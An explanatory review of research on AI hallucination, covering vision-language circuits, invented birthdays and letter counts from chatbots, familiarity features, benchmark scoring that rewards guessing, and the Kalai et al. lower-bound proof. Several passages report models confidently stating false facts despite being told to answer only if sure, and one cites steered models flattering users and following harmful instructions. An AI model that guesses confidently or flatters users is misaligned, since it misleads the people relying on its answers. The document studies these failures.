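In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied the ordinary errors of five models. They added enough noise to the image patches that each model could only guess, then restored one component at a time to its activity from the normal run. If restoring a component shifts the answer, that component carries information that affects the answer. Some components mattered more when the model answered correctly, and others when it reported an absent object.

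Turning down the second group cut false reports on adversarial POPE questions by 40 percent in LLaVA and 76 percent in Llama 3.2 Vision, with the other three models in between. Accuracy fell by at most two points. Turning down random components didn't help, and switching off the first group reduced every model's accuracy to chance. The arrangement of the components differed from model to model, even between two sizes of InternVL3.

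On pictures where the model reported an absent object, restoring components from the first group pushed the answer towards the false "yes". Liu and colleagues take this to mean that expectations from language had taken over the components that normally carry visual evidence. The same result would follow if the encoder had encoded the picture wrongly. The noise would then have removed the incorrect visual information, and restoring the activity that carried it would have brought back the false answer. Because they added the noise after the encoder, their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

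### How the error divides

Exchanging one part while keeping the other is a more direct test. Augustin and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differ only in their language model, and versions of another model, Prismatic, that differ only in their image encoder. These are the results for pictures that had fooled PaliGemma, which they found using written descriptions:

| Part exchanged | False "yes" on these pictures | True "yes" on other pictures |
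|---|---|---|
| Language model: Vicuna | 49% | 87% |
| Language model: Llama 3 | 26% | 81% |
| Encoder: CLIP | 60% | 83% |
| Encoder: SigLIP | 44% | 77% |

Replacing the language model Vicuna with Llama 3 removed nearly half of the false reports, and replacing the image encoder CLIP with SigLIP removed about a quarter. Some of this drop came from answering "no" more often in general, since correct reports also fell, though much less. The comparison may understate the effect of the encoder, because the pictures were selected because PaliGemma, which also uses SigLIP, made errors on them.

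Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, found a smaller effect on POPE. Giving LLaVA-1.5 a stronger encoder raised its accuracy from 84.2 to 86.4 percent, removing about one in seven errors, which include missed objects as well as false reports. Adding random noise, reducing the resolution or using a weaker encoder lowered accuracy to between 73.9 and 82.2 percent. More than one in seven errors could begin in the encoder, since the stronger encoder also makes mistakes.

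These figures don't give a general percentage for each cause, because the effect of an exchange depends on how good the replacement is. The balance also depends on the task. If no picture was supplied, a description of one must come from the language side. Most of the false counts in Rudman and colleagues' experiment must also come from there, because the models had already counted the same objects correctly. For yes/no questions about a real picture, both parts contribute substantially, and the claim that language expectations cause nearly all the false reports is not well supported. Xu and colleagues suggest that language matters more in long descriptions, where the text already written shapes each new sentence. This is plausible, but their encoder exchanges tested only yes/no answers.

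The split almost certainly differs between models too, since changing either part changes the error rate. On the pictures in the table, Qwen2-VL gave a false "yes" 18 percent of the time and Llama 3.2 Vision did so 9 percent of the time. These two models differ from the others in both parts and in their training, so their lower rates don't show which part improved.

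## Language models that invent facts

A chatbot asked for a stranger's birthday has nothing to look at or listen to, so unless it can search, the date has to come from what the model learned in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

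### From the question to a false date

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) traces how Google's Gemma 2 models recall a fact about a name. Early attention heads gather the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads pick out facts linked to the name and carry them to the position where the answer begins. If DeepSeek-V3 works in a similar way, Einstein's name brings up one date, while an obscure name brings up nothing that favours one date over another. The question still makes the model likely to answer with a date.

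Suppose a model assigns "I don't know" a probability of 10 percent and divides the other 90 percent evenly among 365 dates. Each date gets about 0.25 percent, so "I don't know" is about 40 times as likely as any one of them. But the model writes one token at a time. If each digit is a token and dates begin with a two-digit day, 120 of them start with "1", so that digit has a probability of about 30 percent. Even a model that always picks the most likely token will start writing a date. A model that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will write a date nine times in ten, usually a different one each time.

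DeepSeek-V3's three answers fit this explanation. Each looked definite, though the model probably gave every date a low probability. Whisper's invented transcripts are more repetitive because its decoder gives a few stock phrases much higher probability than others, whereas no birthday is much more common than the rest.

### Errors about a text and errors about the world

The birthday question contains nothing that contradicts a false date. Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7.

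The letter-counting error resembles a perception error because the correct answer is in the input, just as the animal is in a sharp photograph. The model receives the word in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. Reasoning can recover evidence that is in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. But reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and when Kalai and colleagues asked R1 for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it gave the wrong title, university and year.

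The birthday is more like the eyebrows in Baker and Kanade's blurred faces, or the X-rays that image-describing models described without being given them, because in each case the input does not determine the answer.

Some questions about a text are an intermediate case. A model should decline to answer if the passage doesn't contain the answer, but it has to check the passage to find out. This task is much like being asked whether there is a dog in a photograph that has none.

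### Signals that a name is familiar

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on one group and not the other. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

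Strongly increasing the unknown-name feature in the smallest model made it refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the model's ability to write to that feature made refusals much rarer. Increasing the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player. The features also affected recall. When the unknown-name feature was increased, the attention heads that normally retrieve facts attended less to the name. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

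In 2025, circuit tracing, a method for mapping which features switch others on or off, revealed a related arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In conversations, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude answered that it had no record of him. When researchers turned up its "known answer" features, it named a sport apparently at random.

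This arrangement can fail when the model has learned a name but not the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image classification that he didn't write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, and reducing their activity enough made Claude decline to answer. The invented dissertation titles may have a similar cause, since Kalai is well known in machine learning.

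These interventions show that the features can control an answer, but not that they normally do. In Claude, the changes had to be large compared with the features' usual activity. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the unknown-name feature normally controls abstention in Gemma. They first repeated Ferrando and colleagues' intervention, which raised abstention on questions about unknown names from 33 to 79 percent. Then they set the feature to a high value within its natural range, at the name's last token only. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. At the far higher value that the original intervention reaches, it rose by 12 points.

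Che and Li also asked the model about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the model's activity at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it. So the activity at that position affects whether the model recalls a fact, but this one feature accounts for little of that effect.

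Che and Li used a broader measure of familiarity, the average difference in activity between known and unknown names, and got different results in different models. In Llama 3.1, copying the unknown-name value into questions about known names reproduced 89 percent of the natural difference in abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown names eliminated only 7 percent. In Gemma, the figures were 27 and 61 percent. Other parts of Llama may make up for the removal. Still, if two language models differ this much on the same task, we have little reason to expect the same circuit in a speech recogniser.

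### When the signal fails to stop the answer

A model can also answer despite an internal signal that it should decline. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on questions with no definite answer, passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Before the model wrote anything, they subtracted the score of the most likely token to begin a refusal from the score of the most likely token to begin an answer. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or declined 97.6 percent of the time.

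In one example the margin was 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as likely as the refusing one (e^3.25 ≈ 26). On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, from 11 percent for one Qwen model to 41 percent for one Gemma model. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had some information about which questions were unanswerable.

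Nguyen and colleagues found that some components in the earlier layers pushed the models towards answering, while later ones pushed towards refusing, often too weakly. But weakness can't be the whole explanation, because amplifying the refusal components even a thousandfold left the rate of false answers largely unchanged. A small classifier trained on the activity of both groups was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding when to answer. This resembles the finding from the image-describing models whose middle layers contained evidence that the final answer didn't reflect.

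Some false answers may stem from a tendency to please the user. *H-Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons associated with false answers and reports that amplifying them made models more likely to accept false premises, flatter users and follow harmful instructions. A follow-up, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), points out a gap in the evidence for one general mechanism. The first paper showed that a classifier based on these neurons worked across datasets but didn't measure whether each dataset would yield the same neurons.

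### Counterparts in image classifiers and Whisper

Engineers often add a check that uses an image classifier's scores to reject unfamiliar pictures. In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, that such checks work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) supports this with classifiers trained on handwritten digits, for which noise was easier to reject than characters from other alphabets. According to *COSTARR* (2025), these checks therefore fail on inputs with unexpected features.

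The classifier's check is similar to Claude's default refusal, which a familiar name can switch off even when the model lacks the fact. But the refusal mechanism is inside the model and can change what it writes, while the check is added to the classifier. Without a check, the classifier has to choose a label. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art. The classifiers' internal activity was less consistent for these images than for familiar classes, which could serve as a warning sign, but they still gave the images many unrelated labels.

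Whisper's no-speech token is a closer counterpart to "I don't know", but it indicates whether the recording contains speech, whereas a familiarity feature reflects what the model has stored. The token also often fails to detect that speech is absent. Aparin and colleagues note that the no-speech probability can stay low while Whisper confidently transcribes noise.

The speaker names that Whisper made up during its development are more like the birthday example. The recordings contained speech, so a no-speech token would have been wrong. Whisper had to learn to leave the names out.

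### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors a model makes after its first stage of training. They separately argue that later training doesn't remove these errors because most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and declining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A model that guessed the birthdays of 1,000 strangers would score about three points and make about 997 false statements.

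"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Nine score answers as right or wrong, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help, so even there "I don't know" may score lower than an invented answer.

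Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a model that answered every question wrongly and stated zero confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

The survey shows what the benchmarks reward but doesn't measure how much this affects models. Developers also choose their own training rewards, and some train models to decline to answer. Google reported that training examples encouraging refusals made Gemma 2 more factual. Kalai and two of his co-authors work at OpenAI, and emphasising public benchmarks partly shifts attention from what companies like theirs choose to reward. Even so, there is some evidence that later training matters. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and less so afterwards.

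Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty, t/(1 − t), is 9 for a target of 0.9. For a target of 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

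This is the threshold rule in another form. A false alarm is now a wrong answer, with C_FA = t/(1 − t), and a miss is a correct answer that the model withholds, with C_miss = 1. The threshold is therefore

C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss) = [t/(1 − t)] / [1/(1 − t)] = t

With a penalty of 9, a false statement counts as nine times as bad as a withheld true one. The gun detector's threshold of 0.01 in the earlier example would correspond to a penalty of only 1/99.

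In another invented example, two models each know the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions. The first declines to answer the other 400. The second guesses, and gets 40 right and 360 wrong.

| Confidence target | Penalty per wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 600 | 640 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 600 | 280 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 600 | −440 |
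| 0.9 | 9 | 600 | −2,600 |

The penalty changes the ranking, but a model can only follow the rule if it can estimate p. DeepSeek-V3 was told to answer only if it knew the birthday, but three times it answered without knowing. Confidence targets are therefore more promising for scoring and training models than as an instruction to existing ones. Kalai and colleagues want them in mainstream benchmarks because developers can easily overlook a separate test for false statements.

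### Whether perception benchmarks also reward guessing

Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet creates the same incentive to guess, because a wrong label and a blank would both score zero. The simplest classifiers have to guess anyway, because they are designed to always output a label, so changing the score alone wouldn't stop them.

Word error rate encourages guessing at unclear words. A wrong guess counts as one substitution and a blank counts as one deletion, so a guess never scores worse than a blank and is sometimes right. When no one is speaking, the incentive is reversed, because an invented word counts as an insertion and a blank adds no error. If Whisper's output simply followed these incentives, it would contain guesses at mumbled words and nothing during noise. But Whisper writes "thank you" over noise, and a better explanation is that its training captions also had "thank you" over noise.

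The incentive account fits image-describing models better. For example, Ahmed and colleagues trained one such model on refusals, which made it much less likely to answer questions about unsuitable pictures.

The account based on benchmark rewards explains very little about phantom braking. A reflected laser pulse can make a car detect an object that isn't there, whatever the benchmark rewards. Drivers also complain about false alarms, so carmakers have a reason to reduce them.

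### How often models guess, and what search and reasoning change

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge across many subjects with a score that penalises wrong answers. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the highest accuracy, at 39 percent each. Their "hallucination rates" were 64 and 81 percent. These can't be shares of all questions, because 39 and 81 add up to more than 100. If they are shares of the questions that the model didn't get right, the results divide roughly like this:

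| | Right | Wrong | Declined or incomplete | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |

The two models would rank equally on accuracy alone. Claude 4.5 Haiku knew less but had a low rate of false answers, so knowing more facts and declining to answer when necessary are partly separate abilities. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, so the figures are a poor guide to false answers in late 2026. The questions were also very hard, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

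*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a range of language models about people with varying levels of fame. Some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others never declined and always wrote a confident-looking biography. Lacking the facts therefore does not inevitably lead a model to invent a biography.

Longer reasoning helps with tasks like counting letters, but Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which neither reasoning nor greater size reliably led models to abstain. Search helps by turning a question about the world into a question about a text. A model that finds Kalai's birthday on a web page only has to copy it correctly. If the search finds nothing, the model must still choose between guessing and saying "I don't know", and ordinary scoring still favours the guess.

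## The proof linking false statements to classification errors

Benchmark rewards may explain why chatbots still guess after their later training, but Kalai and colleagues also studied the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They proved that writing only valid statements is at least as hard, in a precise sense, as sorting valid statements from false ones, which is a classification task like telling dogs from cats in photographs. The proof is the strongest formal argument that a chatbot's false statements and an image classifier's wrong labels have a common cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

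### The Is-It-Valid test

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training data follow a probability distribution p that contains no errors. Training produces a model, p̂, which gives every text a probability. Its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

err = p̂(E)

Real training data contain errors that a model can copy, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher than the minimum their proof establishes.

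They then build a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its texts are valid ones, in the same proportions as in the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to tell them apart. A language model doesn't answer this question directly, so Kalai and colleagues use its own probabilities as a classifier. A text x counts as "valid" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of the test that this classifier gets wrong, then

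err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because most questions have many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense. If T is the set of texts that the classifier accepts as valid, δ is the gap between the model's probability of producing a text in T and the share of the training data in T:

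δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

Suppose the only texts are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It misclassifies only the one valid date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent. The actual rate, 364/365, is almost exactly the same.

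### Why the bound holds

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's only mistakes are the errors it accepts as valid. The |E| errors share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. But the model produces each accepted error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so these texts add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Valid texts make up half the test, so doubling the rejected texts' share of the test gives the proportion of the training data below the threshold. The proportion of the model's output below the threshold must be within δ of this. At most |V| valid texts are below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of the output below the threshold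 must be errors.

This argument uses only counts and probabilities, so it holds for any program that assigns probabilities to texts, whether a neural network or a lookup table. For the same reason, it can't identify an internal process that causes the errors.

### Facts that appear only once

To get a number from the bound, we need err_iiv, which Kalai and colleagues estimate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule connects to a person's name. If a birthday isn't in the training data, training would have gone the same way whatever the date was. We can therefore treat the date as if it were picked at random after training. Any classifier is wrong about such dates half the time on average, and the factor of 2 in the bound doubles this to 1. The model's error rate must then be roughly the probability that a question asks for a fact missing from the training data.

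Alan Turing found a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the record. The chance that the next sighting will be of a species not yet in the record is then about 20 in 100. If many species have turned up just once, there are probably many others that happened not to turn up at all.

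In the same way, Kalai and colleagues count the prompts that the training data answer exactly once and divide by the number of training examples, N. They call the result the singleton rate, sr. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E_c is the set of wrong answers to prompt c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set. The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

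Suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday examples, and 20 percent are singletons. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so

err ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − 145.5/10,000 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

The model must give a false date in at least 18 percent of its answers, minus the calibration term. With a million examples the lower bound would be about 8 percent, and with 10,000 it would be below zero and therefore uninformative. The 18 percent is a share of answers, not of people, and it assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training data mention them. Someone who asked only about obscure people would get false dates far more often.

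The lower bound on the error rate can't be raised much. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a simple program that memorises every date it has seen. For people whose dates it hasn't seen, it declines to answer at the rate found in the training data and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate in this example would be at most about 20 percent.

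Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a similar bound, first circulated in 2023, for a model that writes statements without a prompt and never declines. They illustrate the conflict between prediction and truth with a sentence about someone's tuna sandwich last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is a good suggestion for a phone keyboard to make after "tuna", but a model that writes whole sentences of this kind, with names and places, will nearly always be making them up.

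This account does not explain every invented fact. Books and articles tend to appear many times in training data, on web pages and in reference lists, so Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to invent titles, yet models have often done so. The account may also fail to explain the court cases that ChatGPT made up for the US lawyer, since other documents usually cite a published judgment. Models may make these errors because their capacity is limited and they have to store a great deal of other information. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops a theory in which false statements result from limited memory.

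### How a model can escape the bound

A model that always writes "I don't know" never makes a false statement. This is consistent with the bound because δ is then large. Suppose the training data give a person's birthday 80 percent of the time and "I don't know" the other 20 percent. The model writes "I don't know" 100 percent of the time rather than 20 percent, so δ is 0.8. The classifier rejects the correct date, which makes up 40 percent of the test, so 2 × err_iiv is also 0.8. These two terms cancel, which leaves the lower bound on the rate of false statements just below zero.

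The first stage of training makes such a model less likely, because it rewards giving high probability to the training texts. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 80 percent of the training data but only 70 percent of the model's output. Raising the probability of all these texts together would reduce the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this adjustment has magnitude δ, so a fully trained model should have a small δ if it is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

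Later training has other goals and can increase δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that false statements are inevitable only for base models, which have had only the first stage of training. In a talk on this work, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce the errors to zero. The "must" in the title of his 2024 paper with Kalai is easy to misread on this point. A chatbot can also have a large δ without misjudging its own confidence, for example by declining to answer more often than the writers of its training texts did.

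Poor calibration alone doesn't prevent false statements, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used the assumptions of the 2024 paper to study models that make any statements outside their training data. If there are at least 1,000 unseen statements for every true one, then with at least 99 percent probability, at least 90 percent of the model's new statements will be false, however well or badly calibrated it is. Under these assumptions, a model can avoid false statements entirely only by repeating what was in its training data.

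*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) describes a more optimistic result, a proof by Suzuki and colleagues that enough good data and suitable algorithms can bring the probability of false statements as close to zero as we like. This may be compatible with Das and Srivastava's result, because a model with enough data would need to make fewer new statements.

Das and Srivastava also assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for science, where existing knowledge makes some untested ideas much more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If each candidate has a 10 percent chance of being true, a model drawing on the frontier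 will make, on average, nine false statements for every discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained language models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA with given effects. They checked the proposals against results that appeared after the models' training data ended. Models trained on data with more singletons made more true discoveries. A high singleton rate therefore allows discoveries as well as falsehoods, though under this theory a model that makes discoveries must also make false statements in proportion to its discoveries.

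### Tests on small language models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2024 bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models were bigrams, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records the models produced rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. This is consistent with a minimum equal to the share of facts that appeared only once minus miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

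Miao and Kearns then made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to a few of the training records. Adding an extra copy of about 6 percent of these records halved the rate of false records in some cases. They also trained T5-Small, a small neural language model, on invented biographies. Repeating 5 percent of the biographies ten times in the last third of training cut false outputs by roughly 40 percent. The model's accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed about the same, but without the repetition it would have continued to improve.

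In two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased false outputs, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. This is consistent with the theorem, because poor calibration lowers the minimum error rate but doesn't force the actual rate down. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied so much between models that they treat the bound as a qualitative guide. Kalai and colleagues say the study "largely corroborates" the theory, though Kalai and Vempala also reviewed the paper. All the models were tiny by current standards.

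Das and Srivastava's own experiment is weaker evidence. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new text closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, so the experiment tested whether the text made sense rather than whether it was true.

### When the input contains the answer

The "classifier" in the proof is the language model itself, put to a different use. It is not a separate system with a camera or a microphone. The mathematics can still describe such a system if we treat a photograph as the prompt and a label as the response. For questions with C possible answers, exactly one of them right and no option to decline, the supplement proves that for some threshold

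err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × err_iiv

Suppose an image classifier has ten labels and its top choice is wrong for 10 percent of photographs. In half of the Is-It-Valid test, each photograph comes with its correct label, and the classifier rejects 10 percent of these pairs. In the other half, each photograph comes with a random wrong label. The classifier accepts the pair only if that is the label it chose, which occurs 10 percent × 1/9, or about 1.1 percent, of the time. It therefore gets about 5.6 percent of the whole test wrong. The bound is 2 × 0.9 × 5.6 percent, or 10 percent, which is the error rate we started with. So the bound holds for image classifiers, but it doesn't explain why they make mistakes.

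The singleton bound would explain more, but it doesn't apply to ordinary photographs, because the proof requires the answers to different prompts to be independent. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, but a thousand photographs of dogs help a classifier to recognise the next one. A camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice, so nearly every training photograph is a singleton. If the bound did apply, a well-calibrated image classifier would therefore get nearly every new photograph wrong.

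Silence and empty roads are even less like birthdays. Every silent recording has the same correct transcript, a blank, and a system can learn this from examples. Editing Whisper's decoder stopped most of its invented transcripts without giving it any new information about the sound, so missing knowledge explains those errors poorly. It explains the speaker names that Whisper made up during development much better.

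Kalai and Vempala recognised this limit for text. They saw "no clear statistical argument" that a model must contradict a document it was given, because a program could compare the output with the document and filter out the mistakes. They cite OpenAI's report that it had reduced such contradictions more than errors about the world. Filtering is harder for a speech recogniser because it requires a second system that can reliably tell speech from noise.

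### Causes that perception shares

The general bound covers more than missing facts. Anything that makes the Is-It-Valid test harder also raises the error rate, so Kalai and colleagues can apply the known causes of classification errors to text. One cause is a poor model, meaning one that can't represent the pattern it needs. Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the word "she" or "he" is too far back. If "she" and "he" are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time. A car radar that measures height poorly has a similar problem telling an overpass from an obstacle in the road, because the software never receives an accurate height.

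Distribution shift, where the inputs differ from the training data, also affects both kinds of system. It can produce a wrong answer to an unusual question or a confident label for an image that resembles static. Both are also affected by bad data. Language models repeat misconceptions from the web, and Whisper probably learned its stock phrases from mismatched captions. The proof assumes error-free data, so it doesn't cover this cause, which Kalai and colleagues list separately.

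These similarities are real, but they are between lists of causes. Whisper's stock phrases and a chatbot's false birthdays can both be classification errors even if the phrases come from bad captions and the birthdays from a missing fact, in which case better captions wouldn't supply that fact.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that better calibration doesn't correct a model whose internal picture of the world is wrong, and that a model can misread the right document even after a search finds it. Kalai and colleagues can count such errors under "poor models", and they agree that search doesn't solve everything. But that category is so broad that it would also include lidar software that assumes every laser pulse travels in a straight line, an error that engineers can correct with geometry and no retraining.

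## Experiments looking for one mechanism across images and text

Kalai and colleagues' proof holds for a lookup table as well as for a neural network, so it can't show whether image and text models go wrong in the same way internally. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) looked for a common process in the models' activity. To their knowledge, theirs is "the first study to present a unifying mechanism across both images and text". They hypothesize that a noisy or confusing input makes a model activate extra features for things that aren't there, and that these features lead to false outputs.

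All the models they tested are transformers, the design behind most language models and many image models. A transformer represents each patch of a picture, or each token of a text, as a list of numbers that it updates at every layer. In the version of CLIP that Suresh and colleagues used, this list, x, has 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

x ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + ... + f_m d_m + b

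Each pattern d_i is a feature, its weight f_i measures how active it is, and b is a constant. Each autoencoder for CLIP has 49,152 features. Training rewards a sum that matches x but penalises the total of the weights, and this penalty pushes most weights to zero. A feature counts as active if its weight is above zero.

### Features found in static

Suresh and colleagues gave CLIP 1.3 million images of random static and trained one autoencoder on each layer's responses. To find out what a feature stood for, they ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through CLIP and took the 16 that activated the feature most. If the labels of those 16 were similar enough in meaning, they called the feature interpretable. In the sixth of CLIP's 12 layers, one feature responded to furry dogs and another to cheeseburgers. A feature in the last layer responded to elephants in any pose.

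A large share of the features passed this test. Some also passed a harder one, in which the researchers added the feature to CLIP's activity for 32 unrelated pictures and CLIP gave all 32 the feature's label.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that CLIP imposes familiar concepts on meaningless input, but the features got their meanings from photographs. A feature can be weakly active for some static and strongly active for elephants without CLIP mistaking the static for an elephant, and the paper doesn't report how CLIP labelled the static. The changed labels are better evidence that the features matter. However, the researchers searched for a strength that worked, so the result shows that a feature can control an output, as with the familiar-name features in Claude, but doesn't show that it does so when the input is noise.

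An interpretable feature is not always evidence of something a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to pick out the words that activated the feature. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. A random network still turns the word "dog" into similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" in it. When the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the explanations worked only about as well as guessing.

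This doesn't refute the CLIP result. Heap and colleagues tested only language models. The features from their random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from the trained models became more abstract in later layers. A random network is unlikely to have a feature that responds to elephants in any pose. But Suresh and colleagues describe no comparable baseline, such as static passed through a CLIP with random weights, so we can't tell how many of their features would have passed the test anyway.

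The features also depended on the autoencoder's starting weights. Two autoencoders trained on static with different starting weights shared 35 percent of their features in CLIP's first three layers, but only 14 percent in layers 5 and 6. Suresh and colleagues think the overlap is lower because CLIP explores more concepts in those layers. The lower overlap could equally mean that the autoencoders are less reliable there.

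### Scrambled pictures and scrambled text

In the next experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary photographs and text, then counted how many features were active when they scrambled the input. They cut photographs into squares and shuffled the squares, and they shuffled the words given to Pythia-160m, a small language model with 12 layers. Finer scrambling generally activated more features in the middle layers. The largest increase was 38 features for images, in layer 6, and 81 for text, in layer 9.

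These increases look alike until one compares them with the normal counts:

| | Active features, normal input | Active features, most scrambled input | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 6 | 966 | 1,004 | 4% |
| CLIP, layer 9 | 965 | 966 | 0.1% |
| Pythia, layer 9 | 68 | 149 | 121% |
| Pythia, layer 11 | 32 | 86 | 171% |

Describing both results as an expansion of concepts in the middle layers overstates their similarity. In CLIP, the number of concepts increases by less than 1 percent in every layer except layer 6. In Pythia, it more than doubles in layers 9, 10 and 11, and the largest proportional increase is in the second-to-last layer.

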